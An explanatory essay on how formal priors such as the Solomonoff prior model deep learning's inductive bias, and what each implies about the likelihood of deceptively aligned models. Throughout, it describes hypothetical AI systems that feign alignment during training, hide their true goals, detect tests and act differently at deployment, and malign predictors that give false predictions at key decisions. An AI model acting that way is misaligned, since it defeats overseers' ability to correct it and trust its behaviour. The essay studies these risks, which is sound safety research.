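# Formal priors as models of deep learning's inductive bias, and what each implies about deceptive solutions

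## Why training data alone cannot say which solution a network learns

The inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it pick one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Modern neural networks have so many parameters that an enormous number of different solutions fit any training set, so this bias largely determines what a trained network does on inputs outside its training data. Nobody can write the bias down exactly, so researchers model it with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible solution before anyone has seen any data. Some priors penalise long programs, while others penalise slow computation, big circuits or big weights. AI safety researchers use priors to judge how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only for strategic reasons, and their answer depends on which prior they choose.

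### What training leaves open

A neural network computes an output, such as a label for an image, by arithmetic on the input and a long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first labels are mostly wrong. The training program takes a batch of examples with known labels and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this with new batches is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD (stochastic because the batches are random). After enough steps, the error on the training examples is usually close to zero.

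Zero training error is a weak requirement. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential 2016 experiment in which researchers randomly labelled the images in a standard dataset. The networks still learned all the labels, with only moderately more computation. A network that can memorise random labels could also memorise the correct ones and then fail on every new image. In practice, networks do far better on new images, and the training data cannot fully explain why, because the memorising solution fits the data equally well.

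In a smaller example, every training image shows either a red star, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. A network could learn to sort by colour or by shape, and either rule gets every example right. For a blue star, the colour rule gives B and the shape rule gives A, and the training data doesn't determine which answer is correct. Cotra, who used a version of this example in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, stresses that a network that sorts by colour has made no logical error. Most people would sort by shape, but they would be relying on an assumption of their own.

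Real networks consistently go by colour when other cues would predict the label equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each sufficed to predict the label. They trained three different kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting weights, and tested them on figures that broke the link between the cues. The networks' answers followed colour close to 100% of the time. For two of the three kinds, agreement with every other cue fell to one in three, which is chance with three labels. The networks could also learn the other rules. When only one of the less popular cues could explain the training data, the trained networks used it.

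### Bayes' rule when every candidate fits

Let S be the training set, and let f be one complete solution, meaning one assignment of labels to the training inputs and to some further set T of unseen inputs. With C possible labels, C^|T| such functions agree with S everywhere, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each function once the data are in:

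P(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the prior. The likelihood P(S|f) equals 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 if it gets even one wrong (this assumes labels without noise). P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so it is the same number whichever f one asks about. Functions that miss a label drop out, and for the rest

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S), that is, P(f|S) ∝ P(f).

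In the zero-error posterior, training data eliminate every function that gets an example wrong, but they don't change the relative odds of the rest. The odds between any two remaining functions f and g are still P(f)/P(g), as they were before training. If a prior makes the colour rule nine times as probable as the shape rule, a million more red stars and blue squares leave the odds at nine to one, because both rules fit them. A single labelled blue star would eliminate one of the rules.

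### Why some bias is unavoidable

A learner that gives every function the same prior probability learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen, as a family of results called No Free Lunch theorems shows. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. If we fix the label of one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions give it that label, whichever label we chose. Under the uniform prior, each label therefore has probability k^(n−m−1)/k^(n−m) = 1/k, so the learner can only guess the labels of unseen inputs, however much data it has seen.

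Their worked example has n = k = 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these points, divided equally among the nineteen possible answers. Almost anyone would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits all three points and sends 0 to 9. It is natural to call the first function simpler, but that preference comes from outside the three data points.

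Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience cannot justify the preference, because the same counting applies one level up. If each past problem is a data point, the problems already solved are compatible with every possible next problem, in equal numbers. They apply this to a toy version of evolution in which creatures survive by answering correctly. If the first population is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

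Learning can still succeed, because the theorem counts all functions equally and real problems need not be distributed that way. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a seven-bit logical function. There are 2^64 functions that fit such a training set, and a learner that picks among them uniformly scores at chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions generalised well when the target was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. A learner needs a bias that suits its problems, and calling a bias "simple" does not specify it, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, any prior becomes a simplicity bias under a code that gives its most probable items the shortest names.

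### Deceptive alignment

Training data also leaves open which goal a model learns, and here much more is at stake. A deceptive model performs well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. Cotra describes how one might arise. A model in training to design drugs acquires a drive to understand physics and chemistry, because early on such understanding nearly always leads to better drugs. Later it learns enough to recognise that it is in training and that its trainers want something else. If it pursued physics openly, further training would remove the drive, so it designs the best drugs it can while it waits for a chance to pursue physics.

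*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three classes of model that all perform perfectly on the training objective, the goal that designers try to convey through the training signal. An internally aligned model has that objective as its own goal, encoded directly in its weights. A corrigibly aligned model instead has a pointer to the objective, something like "whatever these people intend", and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is. Both count as aligned because they perform well by pursuing the training objective. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and understands its situation well enough to work out that meeting the training objective is the best policy for now. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which Christ follows the Bible because he wants what God wants, Luther because he wants to do what the book tells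 him, and Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

Hubinger calls the deceptive and the aligned model "behaviorally indistinguishable during training". SGD acts on outputs, so if two models give the same ideal outputs on every training input, both have the lowest possible loss and neither is corrected, apart from any penalty on the weights themselves. Ordinary generalisation mistakes are easier to fix. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right rather than seek the coin. Moving the coin around in training fixes that. This remedy does not work on a deceptive model, because it also behaves well on each new test that trainers add.

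The argument makes strong assumptions. Hubinger supposes training so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands the objective could succeed, and grants that the three classes are not exhaustive. The deceptive model must also always recognise when it is in training. If it failed to, it would behave badly and SGD would change it in response. The models need to match only in behaviour, so their internal computations could differ, and a good enough method for reading those computations would tell the models apart. Without such a method, which model training yields depends on the inductive bias.

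### Why researchers use substitutes, and what the substitutes presume

The bias can be measured directly in small networks. Mingard and colleagues (2020) define it as the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at a given function when it first reaches zero training error. They estimated this probability by training between ten thousand and a million networks per setting and counting how often each function came up, and found it close to what random sampling of weights would give. Nobody can train a frontier language model ten thousand times. Nor could anyone safely count the outcomes that matter here, because a deceptive model would differ from an aligned one only on kinds of inputs that training did not cover.

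A formal prior avoids the counting, because one can tell which of two candidate solutions it favours without training anything, by comparing their program lengths (as in the Solomonoff prior, which weights a program of length L by 2^−L) or their running times. Hubinger uses simplicity and speed this way, as two comparatively well understood parts of the real bias, and concedes that it has other parts.

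Comparing finished solutions makes sense only if the result of training depends little on the path taken to reach it. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Similar training runs produce much the same model when path dependence is low, so one can reason with priors and updates. When it is high, what a network learns early constrains what it can learn later. The bias then has no closed form, and predicting the outcome requires following the order in which features arise.

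The argument about deception is different in that case. Hubinger imagines a model that starts with rough proxy goals and asks which change gives SGD the largest gain for the fewest steps. Internal alignment requires the proxies to become perfect before the model understands its training, which Hubinger thinks unlikely for a complex objective. Corrigible alignment requires an exact pointer, and each refinement of it helps less than the last. Deception only requires turning the existing proxies into long-term goals, after which the model's own planning produces the good behaviour. This argument depends on guesses about the order in which a network acquires goals and knowledge, not on program length or running time.

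The evidence on path dependence is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten random seeds at each of five sizes. It found highly consistent training dynamics, and only two runs were clear outliers in accuracy. But seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. With the same data and settings, the seeds fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that had not. Larger networks were in the successful cluster more often.

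A prior can accommodate differences between seeds, because it gives a distribution over outcomes, and two clusters may be two probable solutions. Order effects are harder to accommodate, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of the examples. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained language model with about a billion parameters and trained copies of it on different final stretches of pretraining text, amounting to roughly 1% of what came before. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about one point of each other. Identical further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then lowered the tendency to refuse harmful requests by 32 points in the copy trained last on ordinary web text, but by 24 points in the copy trained last on safety text. This protection appeared only when the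 safety text came last. It shrank to almost nothing when the final stretch was a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training, so the effect may be modest at realistic scales, but a prior over finished solutions leaves out this kind of hidden difference.

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, while the joint post with Hebbar was mostly agnostic. A commenter on that post suggested that path dependence probably varies between training processes, which fits the later experiments better than one answer for all training. A prior may therefore be a fair guide to only some kinds of training.

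Three questions therefore apply to each candidate prior: which solutions it favours, how well it matches the networks that training actually produces, and how it ranks a deceptive model against an aligned one. The second is hard to answer because most tests of a prior use fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. A deceptive and an aligned model would give the same answers on those inputs, so a prior can pass such tests and still be wrong about deception. Under the zero-error posterior, the ranking is given by the ratio of the total prior probability of the deceptive models that fit the data to that of the aligned models that fit. Training data of the kind described here cancel out of this ratio, so its value depends entirely on what the prior penalises.

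## Program length: Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

One way to define simplicity exactly is by the length of a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f's output for each input. Both definitions assume a fixed universal programming language, meaning one that can express every computable procedure. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior, which became the standard formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

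### Why shorter programs get more weight

The construction uses prefix programs, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so a machine can tell where a program ends. Suppose we feed the machine a long tape of coin flips. It reads bits until they make up a complete program, runs that program and ignores the rest of the tape. Of the 2^N possible tapes of N bits, 2^(N−L) start with a given L-bit program, because the remaining N − L bits can take any value. The program therefore runs with probability 2^−L, and a program one bit shorter is twice as likely to run. No tape starts with two programs, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

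A 64-bit string that repeats 01 thirty-two times can be printed by a short loop, say 20 bits long in some language. A string from 64 coin flips with no pattern to exploit needs a program that contains the whole string plus an instruction to print it, say 72 bits in all. Of the 2^100 tapes that are 100 bits long, 2^80 start with the loop and 2^28 with the copying program. The repeating string is therefore 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) times as probable, although a fair coin would produce either string equally often. Most strings are like the second one, because there are fewer than 2^54 programs shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one 64-bit string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

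The Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all the programs that give the same result. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for a sequence x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the sum leaves out programs that only add unread bits to another program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a string can gain weight by having short programs or by having many of them. For a finite list of labels, the sum equals 2^−K(f) up to a constant factor. Under the zero-error posterior, the odds of f against g are therefore roughly 2^(K(g)−K(f)). If the colour rule's shortest program were ten bits shorter than the shape rule's, the colour rule would be about a thousand times as probable.

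### The invariance theorem and its constant

K depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

U can run a V program with an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, and V can run U programs the same way.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the limits of the invariance theorem. For two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per bit of the string goes to zero as the string grows, but for a fixed string, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing the languages. For example, take any universal language U and any function g, and let V be the language in which the program "0" computes g, while "1" followed by a U program runs that program. V is still universal. The shortest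 program for every other function is one bit longer than in U, but the program for g is now a single bit, so g has at least half of the total prior probability. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for V written in U must include a program for g, so the constant is large whenever g is complex.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves in general that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, one can choose a language that gives those hypotheses any desired relative lengths. Neth's example is a run of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so the prior predicts that a one comes next. The name refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things already observed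 if they are green and to all others if they are blue, so every emerald seen so far is both green and grue.

If the interpreters between two languages take a and b bits, changing the language can shift the difference K(f) − K(g) by at most a + b, so f and g stay in the same order when the gap between their lengths exceeds that sum. The ten-bit gap in the colour example would normally be far too small. An argument that one kind of model has a shorter program than another therefore needs either a large gap or a reason to prefer a particular language.

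Nobody has found a convincing reason to prefer one universal machine over the others. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine would exclude rigged languages, but then the choice of reference machine needs a justification. Muhlstein adds that, by symmetry, every language counts as the simplest when it is the standard.

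Leike and Hutter also show that a bad choice of language can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with the Solomonoff prior, stick to an arbitrary policy. Their language puts about half of the prior on a world where any departure from that policy ends all reward forever. As long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold, AIXI never departs from it. Experience cannot correct the belief, because that world looks exactly like an ordinary one to an agent that follows the policy.

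### What the prior guarantees

The case for the Solomonoff prior rests on a property called dominance. One can rewrite M as a weighted average of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, which between them include every computable one:

M(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x), with w_i = 2^−(length of the code for ν_i).

No term is negative, so M(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x) for every i. The log loss L of a predictor on x is minus the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

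L(M, x) − L(ν_i, x) ≤ −log₂ w_i.

The left side is the regret, the extra loss from using M instead of ν_i, and the right side is the length of ν_i's code. A predictor with a 1,000-bit code can therefore beat M by at most 1,000 bits of total loss, however long the sequence. The inequality holds for every sequence, whatever the source of the data. When a computable rule determines the whole sequence, Leike and Hutter bound the number of wrong predictions at about K(x). Different Solomonoff priors also come to agree, with probability 1, on data from a computable source.

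These guarantees give little protection early in a sequence. If the shortest program for the data is longer than m bits, the bound permits a mistake on every one of the first m predictions. The guarantees also give little protection off-distribution. The predictions of two priors converge because both are repeatedly updated on new data, so if training never covers some kind of input, their predictions about it can differ throughout training.

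### Why no program can compute it

K(x) can't be computed by running every program and keeping the shortest that prints x, because some programs never stop and no general procedure can identify them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows how to approximate K(x) from above by running each candidate program for at most n steps, recording the length of the shortest that has printed x, and repeating with larger n. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

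No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) reproduces a proof by contradiction. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could use it to search for the first string whose complexity is at least m. Only the number m would change from one version of this search program to another, and writing m down takes about log₂ m bits. For large m, the search program would therefore be far shorter than m bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than m bits can print.

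A predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence must also be uncomputable, by an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that Sterkenburg restates. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave no more than 0.5. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

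Supporters of the prior usually answer that computable approximations exist and that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data. Neth objects that these two answers conflict, because computable approximations to two Solomonoff priors need not converge. Limiting the running time makes the problem computable, but solving it can still be very slow. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) obtains efficient prediction by assuming that a time-limited version of K can feasibly be estimated.

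### Short rules that may run for ever

A program's weight depends only on its length. Running time, memory use and the number of sequential steps don't affect it, so a subroutine written once can run a billion times without lowering the program's weight. Memorised facts, by comparison, add a lot of length. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, since each label needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The prior therefore favours a compact rule with a short list of exceptions over a table of answers, even when the table would be much faster to use.

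Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate how much computation a few bits can specify. Among simple machines with five internal states, the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, and its complete table of rules fits in fewer than 50 bits. With six states, the table fits in 60 bits, and one known machine takes more steps to stop than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

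The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program runs, but a neural network produces each output in a fixed number of steps. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short, since it needs little more than the rules of the game. It therefore has a high prior probability, but no network could carry out the search. Language models that write out their reasoning can use more steps, though still a limited number. This matters for deception because a deceptive model might combine a goal that is short to describe with long reasoning about how to behave, and the Solomonoff prior does not penalize the reasoning time.

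### Sterkenburg's objection

Sterkenburg doubts that favoring short programs explains even the ideal predictor's success. Dominance guarantees that success, and it does not require giving a program of length L a weight of 2^−L. One can generate the same class of priors by feeding universal machines flips of a biased coin, and then two programs of equal length may have different weights. The proofs require every computable predictor to have some positive weight, but they do not show that the shortest should have the most.

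The objection is stronger for computable predictors. By Putnam's argument, none of them has the universal guarantee. Each is also biased towards simplicity under some code, so calling a predictor biased towards simplicity is uninformative unless the code is specified. Calling it an approximation to the Solomonoff prior doesn't help, because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable method counts as one under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Even if K were an objective measure of simplicity, no computable predictor would inherit that objectivity.

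Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights favour functions with short descriptions under Lempel-Ziv, a common compression method. Sterkenburg calls the finding "interesting and possibly significant" but sees no use in treating it as a sign of the universal prior. The finding identifies a particular bias, and the next task is to find which data that bias suits.

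This seems right, and it also applies to arguments about deception. Anyone who claims that training favours some kind of model because its program is short has to show that the program is short in a language that matches the bias of the training process. A proof about Kolmogorov complexity in an unspecified language is not enough.

### Length relative to what the learner already has

Six months later, Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They propose measuring length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner already has access to. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no access to the play needs the full text, or a compressed file and the software to open it. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

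Formally, they give the universal machine a second input tape that holds the background information q. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine, with q on one tape and coin flips on the other, prints something that begins with x. The quantity KM^q(x) = −log₂ M^q(x) is then roughly the number of bits needed to describe x to someone who has q. Now take a rival predictor μ_p with code p. The information that p adds about x is the number of bits it saves in describing x:

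MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x).

Their regret theorem states that, for every p, q and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant,

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. In words, a rival can do much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks. The proof uses dominance again: with p on the second tape, a short program can run the rival, so the universal predictor given p loses at most a constant to it. The rest of the gap is what access to p was worth. The bound also stays small for a rival whose code includes an endless supply of random bits. Such code is infinitely long, but the random bits say nothing about x.

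A second theorem limits how much anyone can expect to gain by inventing a better-informed predictor. If a program of r bits generates p from q, with or without random numbers, the expected information that p adds about x is at most r bits plus a constant. So an engineer who starts from q and adds a little new code cannot expect to beat M^q by much, provided that the engineer's thinking is a computable process.

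The reply deals with much of the worry about language. Any programming language that the learner has can go into q, where using it takes only a pointer, while a language rigged in favour of some complex function g is unavailable unless q already contains g. A reference machine must still be chosen, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on one that keeps the constants small. The reply does not address Sterkenburg's point about computability. M^q is as uncomputable as M, and the theorem covers only the exact version, so a real learner that approximates it has no such guarantee. The theorem is also limited to log loss. If one counts mistakes instead, a sequence built against M^q can make all its predictions wrong, while one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues establish an objective comparison between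 learners, but they grant that M^q itself may predict badly.

Whether trained networks resemble M^q is a separate, empirical question. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that language models approximate the universal prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models succeed because of their architecture and training data. It cites an experiment in which a network learned universal prediction strategies from the output of random programs, so the structure came from the program generator. Ebtekar and colleagues reply to this kind of explanation that even such data do not determine the answers on unseen inputs, so generalising well to those inputs requires a bias that was present before training. They do not settle whether that bias extends to short programs in general.

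### What this means for a pretrained network

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text first and then shape its behaviour with much less data. For the second stage, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest letting q be the pretraining data or the pretrained weights. A solution's complexity is then the number of bits needed to specify it given q, and the description can use a short pointer to anything the network has already learned to represent. If the network represents human intentions well, "whatever these people intend" becomes a short description. Knowledge of how developers train and test models also becomes short to specify. An aligned model could use the first and a deceptive model needs the second, so pretraining shortens both models' descriptions and does not by itself determine which is shorter.

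The relative prior can also capture differences that an absolute one leaves out. Lu and colleagues trained copies of a language model on different final stretches of text. If q is the weights, each copy starts the next stage of training with its own prior.

The remaining choice is whether to treat the earlier data as background or as the start of the sequence to be predicted. Suppose the earlier data are n zeros. If a predictor treats them as the start of the sequence, the probability it gives to the next bit being 1 falls to zero as n grows. If it starts afresh with the zeros as background, that probability stays above a fixed floor for every n, because programs are judged only on the new data and a very short program can print a 1. If later training works like a fresh start, the model can draw on a long record of one kind of behaviour in pretraining, but that record is only weak evidence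 that the behaviour will continue.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented word, "saferous", meaning safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training and fails at deployment, every safe response in training is also saferous. In a language with no short name for E, the saferous rule is longer because it has to define E, so the prior favours plain safety. But a network pretrained on text about how companies test and release AI systems may already represent the difference between a test and real use, in which case the condition adds little more than a pointer to the program's length.

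## Why short descriptions have been said to favour deceptive models

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a short program could run long enough for agents with their own goals to arise inside it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this makes the prior "malign", because such agents could take control of its predictions. Hubinger later argued that a deceptive network takes fewer bits to describe than an aligned one, because it can work out at run time how to behave. Christiano's argument is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build and Hubinger's is about trained networks, so one could be right even if the other is wrong.

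### Agents inside a short program

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument with an example. Suppose we use the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room around them. Another might simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the typing. The second takes vastly longer to run, but its code may be shorter, since the universe probably had a simpler starting state than the room has now. A program that runs a different universe could also predict the typing, if the inhabitants of that universe simulate ours.

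Such a program may be very short. Xu illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under one simple rule and can form complex patterns. The rule takes about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language. Xu guesses another 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life would eventually evolve, and 2 for an output channel, such as the instruction "report the state of this cell every so many steps". The total is 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. Evolution may take an astronomical number of steps, but they add nothing to the program's length.

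The inhabitants could eventually work out that their physics is simple, and infer that their universe has a high weight in Solomonoff priors used elsewhere. If they wanted to influence other worlds, they could look for the places in their universe where a short program would most likely read its output, and write predictions there. They would predict some other world accurately until people there relied on the prior for an important decision, and then make a false prediction that served the inhabitants' ends.

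An obvious objection is that a predictor that is right for N bits and then turns malign must be longer than one that stays right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor without goals called Scientist AI, makes a version of this objection. Scientist AI's theories of the world consist of causal variables with a few direct links between them, so a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra instructions, which would lower its prior weight. Xu replies that the program specifies only the physics of a universe, whose inhabitants arrive at the plan by reasoning while the program runs, so it needs no instruction to turn malign. This reply works for the full Solomonoff prior, which includes every program, but it is weaker against a predictor limited to small causal models, in which no civilisation could evolve.

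A later paper on the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues formally that a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior can predict agents without being an agent itself, because training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. That removes one possible source of goals. But a predictor that matches the posterior exactly reproduces any malign hypotheses that dominate it, so it still matters whether the prior favours such hypotheses.

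### Whether the program with inhabitants is really shorter

An honest program has to describe our universe and then specify where in it the data come from, which could take many bits. Christiano's argument works only if the inhabitants can specify part of this information in fewer bits. They can do this by ignoring most worlds and imitating only those in which somebody uses a suitable version of the prior to decide something important. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version that gives the inhabitants' universe a high weight, and that one decision in a thousand matters enough. Concentrating on these cases would save 20 to 30 bits for the version and another 10 for the decision. The honest program doesn't save these bits, because nothing in the prior makes data more likely to come from decision makers than from the inside of a star.

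Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), reduces the question to whether describing the other universe's physics takes more bits than pointing to our planet. Wyeth, a former sceptic, no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it requires a lot to be true. The other universe must be simple and have plenty of computing power. Life must evolve there fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify, and the inhabitants must care about worlds they will never observe. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

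Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter dispute the comparison of lengths in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which defends imitation learners, systems trained to predict what a human would do. If the inhabitants choose what to broadcast by sampling from a distribution over important, exploitable worlds, a program could sample from that distribution itself, without any inhabitants. It would still have to specify which world and which place in it, but so would the inhabitants. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the direct program is simpler and should have more weight. They add that if the program with inhabitants were simpler, we should believe that such beings are producing our own observations.

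Defenders of Christiano's argument answer that the direct program has to specify what makes a prediction important, and to whom. That could take more bits than specifying a simple physics in which life evolves and works out the concept. In a 2021 debate, Cohen also objected that the inhabitants could never learn which part of their universe the program reads, because the output has no effect on anything they can observe. Christiano replied that they could write to many likely channels at once, and that far more output rules read something a powerful civilisation controls than read one particular camera. Nobody has calculated the lengths of these programs, and the disputed savings are tens of bits, which a change of programming language could easily outweigh.

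Wyeth once held a similar view about our own observations but gave it up. Every hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior is computable but the prior itself is not, so none of them describes the predictor as a machine inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, it is therefore a surprising coincidence that the predictor is attached to a decision maker on an inhabited planet, and an exotic explanation may gain more weight than it would for us.

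The argument has less force for trained networks, which cannot simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the Solomonoff part isn't essential. A reader who reviewed Xu's post agrees, and says the argument needs only a predictor that prefers simple explanations, frames them in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate what simple universes usually contain. A very capable network might then infer that somebody is simulating it. But only a network that could already reason extremely well would reach that conclusion, and this gives little reason to think that training selects a deceptive model because its description is short.

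### Comparing objectives

Hubinger's argument addresses that selection. It pictures a model as a world model, which holds its knowledge, an optimiser, which searches for actions that achieve a goal, and an objective, which is the goal. The length of the whole is then

L(model) = L(world model) + L(optimiser) + L(objective).

Given the demanding training that Hubinger assumes, every candidate needs about the same world model and optimiser, so the first two terms cancel. Weighting models by 2^−L, and letting the simplest model in each class stand for the whole class, gives

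P(deceptive) / P(aligned) ≈ 2^(L(aligned objective) − L(deceptive objective)).

(A related counting argument compares how many models each class contains.)

A model with the training objective written into it must encode the whole objective, which takes many bits if the designers want something complicated. A model with a pointer must encode the shortest description that picks out the right thing in every training situation. Hubinger compares a simple pointer to a duckling's rule that its mother is the first thing it sees, which fails if the first thing it sees is a person. A deceptive model must encode only a long-term goal, and any long-term goal will do, because a model whose goal is gold coins and one whose goal is paperclips have the same reason to perform well in training. As the training objective becomes more complex, the aligned models get longer and the simplest deceptive model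 doesn't, so Hubinger expects the deceptive model to be the shortest eventually.

By the same reasoning, a simple training objective is safer. Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining on text would not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple goal. Later training to win human approval could be different.

Complex objectives can also lead to misalignment without deception. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a simplicity bias can lead training to a simpler, less aligned shortcut even when aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the data. Because such a shortcut is less accurate, the zero-error posterior would exclude it but not Hubinger's deceptive model.

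### Is the training objective stored or worked out?

A reader commenting on Hubinger's talk disputes that deceptive models have shorter descriptions. To do well in training, a deceptive model has to know the training objective, and its planner needs a pointer to it, as in "I want gold coins, but for now I should do *that*". An aligned model would need the same knowledge and pointer, and could use the pointer as its goal, so its objective would not need a longer description than the deceptive model's.

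Hubinger's answer depends on the difference between weights and activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes for each input. A simplicity prior penalizes only what the weights store. A deceptive model could store a world model, a planner and the goal of getting gold coins. For each input, the model would reason that pleasing its trainers now will bring more gold coins later, use its world model to work out what they want, and do it. The plan to pursue the training objective would exist only in the activations. Hubinger accepts that this takes extra computation but denies that it makes the model's description longer.

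Each side seems partly right. If every candidate already represents the training objective in its world model, an aligned model doesn't need a second copy of it, and Hubinger's first case, in which the whole objective counts as an extra cost, overstates the gap. But an aligned model does need something in its weights that makes this piece of knowledge its goal, and a deceptive model can do without that. Suppose it takes a bits to select the training objective from the world model and d bits to select the simplest long-term goal, and that deception needs m bits of extra stored machinery. The deceptive model is shorter only if

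a − d > m.

Hubinger treats m as zero. Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), because reasoning about why to perform well in training and when to stop could require extra parameters as well as extra time. The reader who raised the pointer objection adds that a goal about the distant future is useless unless the world model and planner can handle that time span. A model trained on short tasks may lack that ability. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that networks tend to learn robust high-level concepts, and that goals framed in such concepts would extend to longer horizons. In that case, a long-term goal might take little more to describe than a short-term one.

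### Whether models have separate parts

Hubinger expects real models to be "a complex mess" and doesn't claim that they divide neatly into three parts. But the argument depends on that division, because it cancels out two of the parts and compares only the third.

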